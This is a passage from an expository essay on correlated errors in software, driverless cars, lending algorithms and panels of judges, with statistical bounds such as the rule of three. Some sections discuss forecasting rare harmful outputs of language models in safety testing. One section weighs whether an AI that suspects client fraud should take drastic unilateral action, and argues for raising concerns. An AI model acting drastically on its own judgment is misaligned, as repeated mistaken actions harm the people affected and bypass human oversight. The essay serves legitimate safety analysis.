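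CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) attributes the crashes to a mismatch between a template and the code that used it. The template, which was for describing a certain type of attack, had 21 fields, but the code supplied only 20 values. Earlier updates accepted anything in the 21st field, so the program never tried to read it. The July update required a particular value there, so the program looked for a 21st value, read past the end of its list, and crashed the computer.

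An automatic validator had checked the update before its release, but it also wrongly assumed that there would be 21 values, so its approval gave no protection against this error.

The copies on customers' computers had all shared the flaw since February, almost five months before they failed, and four earlier updates of the same type had caused no trouble. They failed together because the input that exposed the flaw reached all of them within minutes of its release, whereas Waymo's cars encountered school buses separately.

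Suppose 8.5 million computers each crashed on one day in a thousand, independently. About 8,500 would crash each day around the world, and someone whose computer crashed could usually borrow another. If they all crashed on the same day, once in a thousand days, the average number of crashes per day would be the same, but the spare computers would be down too. In the running example, a checker that got every case wrong for 78 minutes would make about 540,000 wrong decisions, as many as it normally makes in 54 days.

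### When the same people bear the errors

Errors can also be concentrated on certain people, which affects what an appeal can achieve. Suppose a program makes 10,000 wrong decisions in a day and everyone affected appeals. If a judge with the same error rate but independent errors hears the appeals, about 10 people will receive a second wrong decision. If the same program rechecks the same data, probably all 10,000 will. Even if it repeated only 30 percent of its mistakes, as the fingerprint examiners did with false exclusions, 3,000 people would lose their appeals.

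The system has already failed on these appellants, so they are not average cases. An appeal to the same program is more useful when it adds information, such as a corrected address or a missing payslip, because the program then has a different input.

Applying elsewhere doesn't help much if the other firms use the same program. Suppose 1,000 creditworthy people each apply to three banks, and each bank wrongly rejects 100 of them:

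| Number of banks that reject the applicant | People, if the banks err independently | People, if all use one program |
|---|---|---|
| None | 729 | 900 |
| One | 243 | 0 |
| Two | 27 | 0 |
| Three | 1 | 100 |

Both arrangements produce 300 wrong rejections. When the banks share one program, fewer people are ever wrongly rejected, but 100 people cannot get a loan anywhere, compared with one when the programs are separate. Sharing a program therefore does more harm, because a home buyer rejected by one bank out of three has some extra paperwork, while a home buyer rejected by all three cannot buy the house.

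Much of the current discussion of this problem goes back to *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021), which studies competing firms that rank job applicants. The paper proves that firms can make worse hires overall when they all use the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate than each firm's own recruiters and is the better choice for each firm whatever its rival does.

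A much simplified version of their model shows how this can happen. Two firms have one vacancy each, and one applicant is outstanding. Each firm's recruiters miss her 20 percent of the time, while the algorithm misses her only 5 percent of the time. If both firms rely on their recruiters and the errors are independent, both miss her 4 percent of the time (0.2 × 0.2). If both use the algorithm, they both miss her whenever it does, which is 5 percent of the time.

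Neither firm has a reason to go back to its recruiters on its own. If its rival uses the algorithm, a firm hires the outstanding applicant 47.5 percent of the time if it uses the algorithm too, and 42 percent of the time if it relies on its recruiters. But if both firms had kept their recruiters, each would have hired her 48 percent of the time.

The result depends on the recruiters' errors being close to independent. If the second firm's recruiters overlook more than 25 percent of the applicants the first firm's recruiters overlooked, instead of 20 percent, the algorithm gives the better result. A rate above 25 percent seems quite likely, because recruiters read the same CVs and often share prejudices. The argument against a common algorithm is therefore weaker where human judgement is already uniform, and it weakens further as the algorithm becomes more accurate.

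Different programs can also fail the same people. Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) examined commercial text, image and speech systems from companies such as Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft. The study used the predictions of nine models on 1.7 million data points from 2020 to 2022, according to Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023). In every group of models they studied, the models for a task all succeeded or all failed together more often than they would by chance, and some people got a wrong result from every available system.

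Making one model more accurate helped these people less than the gain in accuracy would suggest, because the model improved mainly on cases that the other models already classified correctly. In the table of banks, this would be like one bank correcting its mistakes about applicants whom the other two already accept.

Part of the overlap may come from inputs that are difficult for any system, such as a blurred photograph or a noisy recording, which can make models fail together even if they have nothing in common. That explanation fits less well with the study's results on 656 images of skin lesions. Three models succeeded or failed together more often than chance on darker skin, and slightly less often than chance on lighter skin. Two dermatologists who judged the same images showed no such difference between skin tones. If the images of darker skin had been harder to read, the dermatologists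 would probably have had the same trouble, though two doctors are a very small sample.

The study measured wrong classifications, not rejected applications. Toups acknowledges that the researchers did not know where companies were using these systems or whom they affected, so they could not say how much harm the shared failures did.

### Whether a shared flaw is easier to correct

A good argument for uniform systems is that a shared flaw is easier to notice than thousands of unrelated mistakes, and the system's owner can correct every copy at once. Waymo's engineers identified the school-bus fault in October 2025 because they were investigating a rise in such events, and the last car received the new software eight weeks after the first known incident. A software update cannot correct the drivers of the five other vehicles that passed the same bus in Austin on 12 January.

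An owner can sometimes protect people before it has a proper repair. Waymo's cars had another fault that could lead them to drive into standing water on faster roads. While the company was developing a remedy, it restricted where and in what weather the cars could operate, and all affected cars had these restrictions by 20 April 2026, according to NHTSA.

But a shared flaw is easier to notice only if someone can see the errors and compare them. Users can tell when their computer crashes, but a wrongly refused loan looks like any other refusal, both to the applicant and to the bank, which may never learn that the applicant would have repaid. The pattern is even harder to see across several companies. Kathleen Creel, a philosopher who worked on the study with Toups, warns that providers "may not be aware that their systems are all failing the same people".

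Correcting every copy at once requires an owner who controls them all, as Waymo does. When several companies' products fail the same people, each company can repair only its own. The copies must also be able to receive the correction. CrowdStrike withdrew its update after 78 minutes, but this did not fix the computers that had already crashed. TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage* reports that staff had to apply the workaround by hand on each computer unless they could automate it. About 99 percent of the usual number of Windows machines were back online by 29 July, ten days after the outage began.

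A correction sent to every copy can also introduce a new shared flaw. Waymo's school-bus fault and CrowdStrike's crash both came from routine updates, and CrowdStrike has since started releasing such updates in stages.

So the reply holds best when errors are visible, each minor, and spread over enough time for one owner to react. It is much less reassuring when errors go unnoticed or cannot be undone, or when most of the damage happens on the first day. In the extreme case of ten million wrong decisions on one day in a thousand, a correction the next morning is too late to prevent any of them, though a bank could still unblock the payments.

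### Copies of one AI model

Every copy of a given version of an AI model has the same weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds. Two copies can still answer the same question differently, because their output is usually partly random. But their errors are closely related, as in the estimation experiment described earlier.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. It says that training is far from perfect and that people need to be able to correct a model's harmful values or mistaken views "before they proliferate". It also says that because Claude talks to so many people at once, nudging them towards its own opinions could affect society far more than one person doing the same. A bias in one model pushes all its users the same way, whereas the biases of a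 thousand newspaper columnists differ and partly cancel out.

In the constitution, Askell and colleagues address repeated errors most directly when they discuss what Claude should do if it finds evidence, in the middle of a task, that a client is carrying out a massive fraud. They give several reasons for caution, including that Claude often lacks context and that someone may have planted the evidence to deceive it. Another is that Claude operates at scale, so "errors can compound or be duplicated across conversations", with consequences that may be more serious or harder to correct. They conclude that Claude should generally raise concerns or decline to continue rather than take drastic action on its own.

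An accountant who mistakes an unusual but legal arrangement for fraud might make one false accusation, but a model that makes the same mistake might accuse every company that uses the arrangement, because all its copies share the flaw. Updating the model could prevent further accusations but could not undo those already made.

Inaction can be duplicated too, which weakens this argument. If a model wrongly dismisses the signs of a certain type of fraud, it may do so for every company that commits it. Scale by itself is a reason to get the model's behaviour right, but not to prefer doing less. The constitution also does not treat unhelpfulness as automatically safe.

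There is a stronger case for raising concerns than for staying silent, because raising them leaves the decision to a person who can investigate. Different people will handle the concerns in different conversations, and they are less likely than copies of one model to all make the same mistake. But this protection depends on their looking at the evidence themselves, because people who accept whatever the model tells them will repeat its errors.

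## Why testing before release misses rare errors

A single release can give every copy of a system the same flaw, so developers test for flaws beforehand. Tests find common errors quickly but often miss rare ones, because a system handles far more cases in use than in testing. For example, an error that occurs once in a million cases has a 99 percent chance of not appearing in 10,000 tests. If the released system handles ten million cases a day, that error will occur about ten times a day.

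### The rule of three

Suppose a system passes n independent tests without an error. If its error rate is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)^n. A high error rate would make a clean run very unlikely, so a clean run is evidence against a high rate. By convention, statisticians reject any error rate that would give a clean run less than 5 percent of the time. The highest rate they cannot reject satisfies

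(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

This is the *rule of three*, and 3/n is the 95 percent upper bound on the error rate.

| Tests without an error | Upper bound on the error rate | Expected errors a day at that rate, in ten million decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 |
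| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 |
| 30,000,000 | 1 in 10,000,000 | 1 |

A system that passes three million tests without an error could still have an error rate of one in a million, which would mean a thousand errors in a billion uses. To lower the upper bound to one expected error in N uses, testers need 3N tests without an error, three times the number of uses.

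The true error rate may be far below the bound, or zero. If the system makes one error during the tests, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and if it makes two, the bound rises to about 6.3/n.

The probability that an error rate is below one in a million depends on what one had reason to believe before the tests as well as on the test results, so a 95 percent bound of one in a million doesn't mean that this probability is 95 percent. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, consider an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate. If a program has run for a time t₀ without failing, this observer should put its chance of running for a further time t without failing at t₀/(t₀ + t). The program therefore has an even chance of failing within another period as long as the test. By the same formula, a payment checker that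 had passed three million tests would have a 23 percent chance (3/13) of getting through its first ten million payments without an error.

### When tests resemble one another or differ from real use

Testers can run many more tests without gaining more evidence. Suppose they take 3,000 payments and make a thousand slightly altered versions of each. They now have three million tests, but if the checker treats all versions of a payment alike, they have learned about only 3,000 cases. The upper bound on the error rate is then one in a thousand, rather than the one in a million that three million independent tests would give.

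A large and varied set of tests can still leave out a type of case. Suppose 1 percent of real payments are refunds in a foreign currency, and the testers included none. Their results put an upper bound on the error rate for the other 99 percent but give no information about these refunds. If the checker gets all of them wrong, it makes 100,000 errors a day, and more tests of the same kind would not have revealed the problem.

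Littlewood and Strigini require test cases to be statistically representative of real use. This is hard to arrange for a new product because its users may do things nobody expected. They also knew of no way to convert a failure rate measured in one environment into a rate for another, so one customer's experience can't be used to work out how often the product will fail for a customer in a different environment.

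Graders also have to notice the errors. If they catch only half of them, the bound doubles to 6/n. If they make the same mistakes as the system, as CrowdStrike's validator did, they will pass every faulty case. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observe that faster computers have made very long test runs practical. The main doubts then concern the equipment that runs the tests and the method of judging the results.

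### Software that must almost never fail

A common requirement for critical equipment in airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Even at that limit, 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993), calculates how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. One copy would run for more than a million years, on average, before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would still be 114 years, and a single failure would give only a very rough estimate of the failure rate.

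Correcting each fault found in testing and projecting the improvement forward may not avoid the wait. Butler and Finelli made such a projection from an earlier experiment, in which a program failed on 98 percent of inputs with one fault removed and on 0.08 percent with six removed. If the trend continued, the program would meet the aviation requirement after 23 corrections, but the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years of testing to appear.

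Progress slows because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. The rest are harder to find, and correcting them improves the program less. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A tester with one copy would almost certainly never see such a fault, but with five million copies in constant use, the same fault would cause nearly three errors a day.

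Other evidence can supplement testing, but usually not enough. Suppose a developer's last ten products all met their reliability targets. An observer who started with no opinion of the developer's methods should give the next product an 11/12 chance of meeting its target, which is encouraging but far from certain. A mathematical proof can cover inputs that nobody tested, but it can contain mistakes, and it applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may differ from the real ones.

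Some software is extremely reliable. The Bell system's telephone switches in the US reportedly stayed within a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. But the evidence for their reliability came from the use of many switches, not from tests before release.

What testing can establish also depends on the system. Butler and Finelli calculate that 16 months of testing could be enough for a program that receives only one input a day, if each test takes a tenth of a second. Littlewood and Strigini likewise reject the fixed numerical limit that other writers attribute to them. A payment checker is a fairly favourable case because a computer can quickly run 30 million old payments through it, although it is difficult to find out which of those payments were really fraudulent.

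### The miles driverless cars need

Cars on public roads are harder to test quickly. In 2013, the US had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven. *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock (2016), calculates how far driverless cars would have to go without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that their death rate was no higher than that of human drivers. By the rule of three, they would have to go 275 million miles, the distance over which human drivers would have about three deaths. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

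Measuring the rate takes much longer than showing that it is below a limit. To estimate a rate of this size to within 20 percent, Kalra and Paddock would need to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles of driving, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. They concluded that test-driving alone could not demonstrate safety before cars went on sale.

Driverless fleets have since become much larger. Waymo (2026) reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, up from just over 220 million at the end of March. At that pace of about four million miles a week, it would have passed 275 million in early July and 350 million before December.

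Driving 275 million miles completes the demonstration only if there are no deaths. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two would raise it to 578 million. The national death rate is also a poor benchmark for Waymo's cars, because it covers every kind of road and includes motorcycles, while Quartz (2026) reports that the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance.

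The cars' software has also changed as the miles accumulated. Miles driven with an old version are good evidence about a new one only if the update did not make the cars less safe, and one update introduced the school-bus fault. If the mileage count restarted with every release, Waymo would need about 16 months at its present pace to test each one.

More frequent accidents are much easier to study. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from IIHS, a safety institute funded by US insurers, covers about 50 million driverless miles, in which Waymo's cars had 64 crashes serious enough to report to the police. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rate as 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

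That is strong evidence about crashes in general, but much weaker evidence about deaths. Human drivers would average only about half a death over 50 million miles, so a fleet no safer than they are would more likely than not have none. In Waymo's later comparison, over 220 million miles, its cars had 94 percent fewer fatal and serious-injury crashes combined than human drivers in the same areas. This makes a low death rate much more plausible, but only if serious and fatal crashes have similar causes.

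Most importantly, Waymo collected this evidence while carrying passengers. Any flaw that took 200 million miles to appear would have appeared in traffic.

### Forecasting rare outputs from near misses

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that events testers almost never see will occur once the public uses a model. But testers can also learn from queries that a model answered safely, because it might answer the same query badly on another attempt. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), a study led by Anthropic researchers, Jones, Tong and colleagues use such queries to forecast failures.

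Researchers first measure the probability that the model produces the unwanted output for each test query. They can submit the same query hundreds of times and count the unwanted outputs. For a specific output, they can calculate the probability directly from the probabilities the model assigns to each successive piece of text. A query that has never produced a bad answer might still have a one in 10,000 chance of producing one.

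The probability of a bad output varies enormously between queries, so a few queries often account for most of the risk. Suppose 999,999 queries each have a one-in-a-billion chance of a bad output, and one query has a 50% chance. The first group contributes about 0.001 expected bad outputs in total, and the single query contributes 0.5. A forecaster therefore needs to estimate the highest probability among all the queries the model will receive.

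To estimate this, Jones and colleagues look at how the largest probabilities grow with the number of queries. Imagine a test of 1,000 queries in which the top 1 percent have a probability of at least 10⁻⁶ and the top 0.1 percent at least 10⁻⁴. Going from one query in a hundred to one in a thousand has multiplied the exponent by two-thirds, from 6 to 4. If each further tenfold step does the same, the forecast is:

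| Number of queries | Exponent | Likely size of the largest probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (measured) | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.19 | 1 in 15 |

These points form a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales for both the exponent and the number of queries. The researchers fit the line to the ten highest probabilities in the test and extend it. They give each probability p a score ψ = −log(−log p). For the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score is approximately aψ + b. Extreme value theory, the mathematics of maximums, provides some support for this. It shows that the maximums of many distributions approach one of three standard forms, and one of these, the Gumbel distribution, gives a straight line. The researchers assume that the scores follow this form rather than one of the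 other two.

The total risk can come from many low-probability queries rather than from the most dangerous one. If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a bad output, at least one probably will. Jones and colleagues therefore forecast the total risk separately, using the measured probabilities for ordinary queries and the line for the most dangerous ones.

The method was tested on several Claude models, with up to 100,000 queries on each of 19 harmful topics. Forecasts of the risk at 90,000 queries, made from only 900, were within a factor of ten of the true value 86 percent of the time. For forecasts of the largest probability, the reported figure was 72 percent. This margin is generous, since a forecast of 1 in 1,000 would count as a success if the true value were 1 in 100.

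Some forecasts were much worse. Across all the sample sizes, the average miss for the largest probability was a factor of about 50, so a minority probably missed by a factor of thousands. The average absolute difference was below 0.02, so many of these errors were between two very small probabilities. The method was still better than fitting a standard curve to all the queries, which missed by a factor of about 250 on average. It underestimated the risk 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the standard curve. An underestimate could lead a developer to release a dangerous model.

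The forecasts depend on only ten queries, so an unlucky sample can skew them. A small test may also miss the most extreme queries, which could follow a different pattern. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts for up to 1,000 times as many queries as the test used. They expect the method to work for billions of queries, but generating enough to check would be too expensive.

Forecasting from near misses also depends on test queries that resemble real ones. The study drew both from the same source and did not examine what happens when they differ. People who try to misuse a model change their queries when one fails, and ordinary users find new uses for it. The method gets more information from each test, but it cannot make up for kinds of queries missing from the tests.

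There may also be no near misses to measure. If a payment checker always gives the same answer to the same payment, its probability of getting that payment wrong is either 0 or 1, so repeating the test reveals nothing. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) studies a similar case, in which each input determines the model's output and only the input is random. It estimates the chance of a particular output directly and suggests using such estimates to improve the forecasts of Jones and colleagues.

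*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) builds on these forecasts by combining a more efficient way of measuring each query's risk with a forecast of the worst unseen query. Its test used 25 paraphrases of each of 309 queries, with 30 percent of the total used to make the forecast and 70 percent standing in for real use. This was a fairly easy test, because the second set was little more than twice as large as the first. If paraphrases of the same query fell into both sets, the sets were also unusually similar.

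*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) trains AI agents so that their results on a small set of tasks better predict their worst results on a large set. Developers can also simulate real use, but *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that OpenAI's simulations lose resolution when events are rare enough. Developers therefore still have reason to audit models after release.

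### When the calculation itself may be wrong

All these bounds and forecasts rest on assumptions, and an assumption can be false. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that this possibility dominates when the calculated risk is tiny. Suppose a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That is the probability if the report's argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe, A the event that the argument is sound, and ¬A the event that it is flawed. The full probability is

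P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | ¬A) P(¬A).

In this example, the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening. The chance that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens is therefore one in a million, while the chance that the catastrophe happens even though the argument is sound is just under one in a billion. The total is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

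One in a thousand is not a pessimistic estimate of the chance of a serious flaw. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. They also examine a safety analysis for a particle collider that put the risk of one type of disaster below two in a billion per year. The analysis had about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of an error at each step would give a 0.3 percent chance that the analysis contained a flaw.

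P(X | ¬A), the chance of disaster if the argument fails, is the hardest number to justify. A bad argument can still have a true conclusion. Two researchers found a flaw in the safety case for the same collider after it had been running for five years, but their corrected calculation still put the risk below one in a trillion a year. If P(X | ¬A) is also tiny, the total stays small. The formula therefore gives a reason to distrust the original figure, but not a reliable replacement for it.

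A mistake could also have made the risk look too high, but an estimate of one in a billion can be too high by at most one in a billion, while it can be too low by much more. People can still trust some small probabilities, such as the odds of a lottery, because they know how the lottery works and can check the predictions against many draws.

Physicists have quoted probabilities much smaller than one in a billion. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote a safety analysis for the Large Hadron Collider, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. The physics may well justify that number if the argument is sound, but nobody can be that sure that the argument is sound.

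For the payment checker, three million tests without an error give an upper bound of ten errors a day. But suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the testers left out a kind of payment that makes up one case in a thousand and that the checker always gets wrong. That kind of payment would cause 10,000 errors a day, so a 1 percent chance of it adds an average of 100 errors a day, ten times the bound.

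More tests of the same kind would not reduce that 100, but a separate line of evidence might. If two safety arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and their flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. If they share an assumption that may be mistaken, that chance could be as high as one in a thousand, so Ord and colleagues ask for independent arguments.

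## How correlated errors weaken agreement between judges

People trust agreement between judges for much the same reason they trust two independent safety arguments. The best-known mathematical case for this trust is the theorem the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

Suppose an odd number of people vote on a yes-or-no question that has a right answer. The theorem has two premises:

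- *Competence*: every voter has the same probability of being right, and it is greater than one half.
- *Independence*: whether one voter is right makes no difference to the probability that another is.

If both premises hold, the majority becomes more likely to be right as voters are added, with a probability that approaches 1. For example, if each voter is right 60 percent of the time, a majority of three is right 65 percent of the time, a majority of 11 about 75 percent, and a majority of 101 about 98 percent.

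The votes behave like tosses of a coin that comes up "right" 60 percent of the time. With many votes, the share that are right settles near 60 percent and almost never falls below half. If each voter is right only 40 percent of the time, the majority of a large group is almost certain to be wrong.

According to some jury theorems, a big enough crowd never errs. That is hard to believe, and the entry on jury theorems in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests treating such theorems as arguments against their own premises. The independence premise is the obvious one to doubt, since voters share so many sources of error.

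Some dependence does no harm, however. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026), which reviews earlier work on the theorem, describes a result showing that large electorates can still find the truth if the average correlation between voters becomes small as their number grows. For example, if a million voters live in villages of 100, and everyone in a village votes the same way but the villages err independently, they are as good as 10,000 independent voters, which is still plenty. A misleading broadcast that reaches every village is much worse, because it correlates the errors of all the voters.

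### Three checkers who share some of their errors

The bank accepts a decision without closer examination only if all three payment checkers agree, which is a stricter rule than majority voting. If their errors are independent, at least two of them err on about three cases in a million, so at ten million cases a day a majority vote would produce about 30 wrong decisions a day. All three err on 0.001 × 0.001 × 0.001 of cases, or one in a billion, which is one wrong decision every hundred days. But requiring all three to agree means the bank has to examine about 30,000 disagreements a day.

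Now suppose that all three checkers share one in ten of their errors, perhaps because they look up customers' addresses in the same faulty database. Each checker still errs on one case in a thousand, so testing them separately would show no difference. But all three make the shared errors on the same cases, so the joint failure rate c is now 1 in 10,000, and 1,000 wrong decisions a day pass unopposed. The checkers' other errors still coincide less than once in a hundred days, so nearly all the unopposed wrong decisions come from the shared errors.

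One checker alone would make 10,000 wrong decisions a day. Requiring agreement cuts that number by a factor of ten, which is still useful, but it would cut it by a factor of a million if the checkers' errors were independent.

A much smaller overlap would also be enough to spoil the calculation:

| Share of each checker's errors common to all three | Wrong decisions a day |
|---|---|
| None | 0.01 |
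| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.02 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 |
| 1 in 10 | 1,000 |
| All | 10,000 |

To rely on the figure of one in a billion, the bank would need to know that fewer than one in a million of the checkers' errors have a common cause. It could hardly learn this from tests, because by the rule of three, showing that c is below one in a billion takes three billion cases without a joint failure. That is 300 days of the system's entire work, and someone would have to know the right answer to every case. A claimed joint failure rate this low will therefore usually come from multiplying the separate error rates, which assumes that the errors are independent when that is still in question.

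### The joint error rate of two judges

For two judges, the correlation ρ and the separate error rates are enough to determine how often both are wrong. Rearranging the definition of ρ, in the form that allows for unequal error rates p₁ and p₂, gives

c = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

The first term is how often both would err by chance, and the second is the addition due to correlation. When errors are rare, the first term is tiny, so even a weak correlation can make the second term much larger. For two checkers who each err on one case in a thousand:

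| Correlation between the checkers (ρ) | Cases a day on which both are wrong |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 0.001 | 20 |
| 0.01 | 110 |
| 0.1 | 1,009 |
| 0.5 | 5,005 |
| 1 | 10,000 |

A correlation of 0.001 is too small to notice in most studies, but here it doubles the number of joint errors. A correlation of 0.1, which many people would call weak, multiplies that number by a hundred. If the checkers were each wrong 30 percent of the time, the same correlation of 0.1 would only raise their joint error rate from 9 percent to 11.1 percent. So a correlation that does little harm when judges are often wrong can remove most of the benefit of a second opinion when they are very accurate.

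The rate at which both judges are wrong, c, can't exceed the smaller of their error rates, and this also limits ρ. Suppose one checker errs on 1 case in 1,000 and another on 1 in 100. If the worse checker repeats every mistake of the better one, c is 1 in 1,000, and the second opinion never catches an error by the better checker. Yet ρ is only about 0.31, which could be mistaken for a modest overlap, because most of the worse checker's errors are not shared.

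### The effective number of judges

A common way to describe the loss from correlation is to ask how many independent judges would do as well. Suppose k judges each estimate a quantity, such as next year's sales, and their errors have variance σ². If the errors are independent, the error of the average estimate has variance σ²/k. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the variance is

(σ²/k)[1 + (k − 1)ρ].

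The bracket has the same form as the one for daily error counts, with correlation between judges in place of correlation between decisions. An average of n independent judges would have variance σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of judges:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

As k grows, n approaches 1/ρ and never exceeds it. The formula goes back at least to the statistician Leslie Kish in 1965. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, derive it for experts whose errors are all equally correlated, and remark that the upper bounds on what dependent sources can provide "tend to be remarkably low". Some values are:

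| Correlation (ρ) | 3 judges | 10 judges | 100 judges | Ceiling (1/ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

When the correlation between judges' errors is 0.5, a panel of any size is worth no more than two independent judges, and a panel of three already reaches three-quarters of that limit.

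The correlation has to be between the judges' errors, not their opinions. Broomell and Budescu's *Why Are Experts Correlated?* cites a study in which thirteen managers and salespeople at *Time* magazine forecast how many pages the magazine would sell each year. Their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60. If their errors were correlated that strongly, the thirteen would be worth only 1.6 independent forecasters. But forecasts, like the two doctors' verdicts on the X-rays, can agree because they are right, so the correlation between their errors could be quite different.

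A large panel can also look more reliable than it is. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, separates each judge's lasting bias from noise that varies between judgements. In his example, twelve judges trained alike have biases correlated at 0.9, while their noise is independent. Averaging their scores reduces the noise to 29 percent of one judge's, but reduces bias only as much as averaging 1.1 independent judges would. If the same twelve scored the same candidate again, their average would barely change, but it would still be almost as biased as one judge's score.

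The effective number of judges can be seriously misleading when errors are rare. In the running example, where all three checkers share one error in ten, the correlation between any two is almost exactly 0.1. The effective number is therefore 3/(1 + 2 × 0.1) = 2.5, as if the bank had lost only half a checker. Applying the formula for independent checkers to 2.5 gives a shared error in about one case in 32 million (0.001 to the power 2.5), or one wrong decision every three days. The bank actually makes 1,000 wrong decisions a day, 100,000 times as many as it would with three independent checkers.

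The formula correctly measures the spread of an average, not how often all the judges are wrong together. Every error contributes to that spread, including those that only one judge makes. Nine-tenths of each judge's errors are independent, so the average behaves almost as if all of them were. A rule that requires unanimity already catches the independent errors, and the errors that remain depend entirely on the other tenth. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applies the formula to the right-or-wrong verdicts of AI models but also counts the cases on which all of them fail, which is safer.

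### Why correlations between pairs are not enough

For three or more judges, even exact knowledge of every error rate and every pairwise correlation does not determine c. Three coins are enough to show this. Suppose three judges know nothing and guess, so each is wrong half the time. The first two toss separate fair coins. The third judge's result can depend on theirs in several ways (R means right and W means wrong):

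| The third judge is wrong | Equally likely results | All three wrong | Majority wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| when the first two differ | RRR, RWW, WRW, WWR | 0 | 3/4 |
| on the toss of a third coin | all eight combinations | 1/8 | 1/2 |
| when the first two match | RRW, RWR, WRR, WWW | 1/4 | 1/4 |

In every row, each judge is wrong half the time. For any two judges, the four possible results (RR, RW, WR and WW) are equally likely, so every pair is independent and every correlation is zero. But all three judges are wrong together 0, 1/8 or 1/4 of the time, depending on the row.

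The order of the last column is also reversed. The majority is wrong most often in the arrangement where the judges are never all wrong. The panel's decision rule, majority or unanimity, can therefore determine whether a given form of dependence is harmful.

Even when errors are rare and the judges are good, the correlation between pairs of judges does not determine how often all of them are wrong together. Suppose three checkers each review the same ten million cases a day and err on one in a thousand, with a correlation of 0.1 between every two. Each pair is then wrong together on about 1,009 cases a day, and the effective number of judges is 2.5, whether or not the pairs share the same errors. All three checkers are wrong on those 1,009 cases if they are the same for every pair. If each pair is wrong together on different cases, the three are never all wrong, and requiring unanimity catches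 every error.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that this is true in general for three or more judges, though he notes that the underlying mathematics is old. He concludes that people who combine AI models should measure directly how often all of them fail. Zhang (2026), in *Unanimously Bullish*, makes the corresponding point about majorities of three. According to *Majority Correctness in Social Networks*, the economist Kaniovski showed in 2010 that groups with the same pairwise correlations can differ greatly in how often their majority is right.

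Estimating c from pairwise correlations therefore requires an assumption about why the errors coincide. Two such explanations have well-developed mathematics, and neither requires contact between the judges.

### Common evidence

If the wind blows an innocent person's hair to the scene of a crime, every juror who hears about the hair may draw the same wrong conclusion. Dietrich and List (2004) use this example in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* to criticise Condorcet's premise that jurors' judgments are independent.

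In Condorcet's model, each vote depends directly on whether the defendant is guilty. In Dietrich and List's model, guilt or innocence affects what evidence exists, and the evidence affects the votes, so the votes are independent given the evidence but not given the truth. For example, an observer who knows that the defendant is guilty and sees the first ten jurors vote to acquit will conclude that the evidence is probably misleading and expect the eleventh juror to acquit too. Under Condorcet's premise, the first ten votes would not help the observer predict the eleventh.

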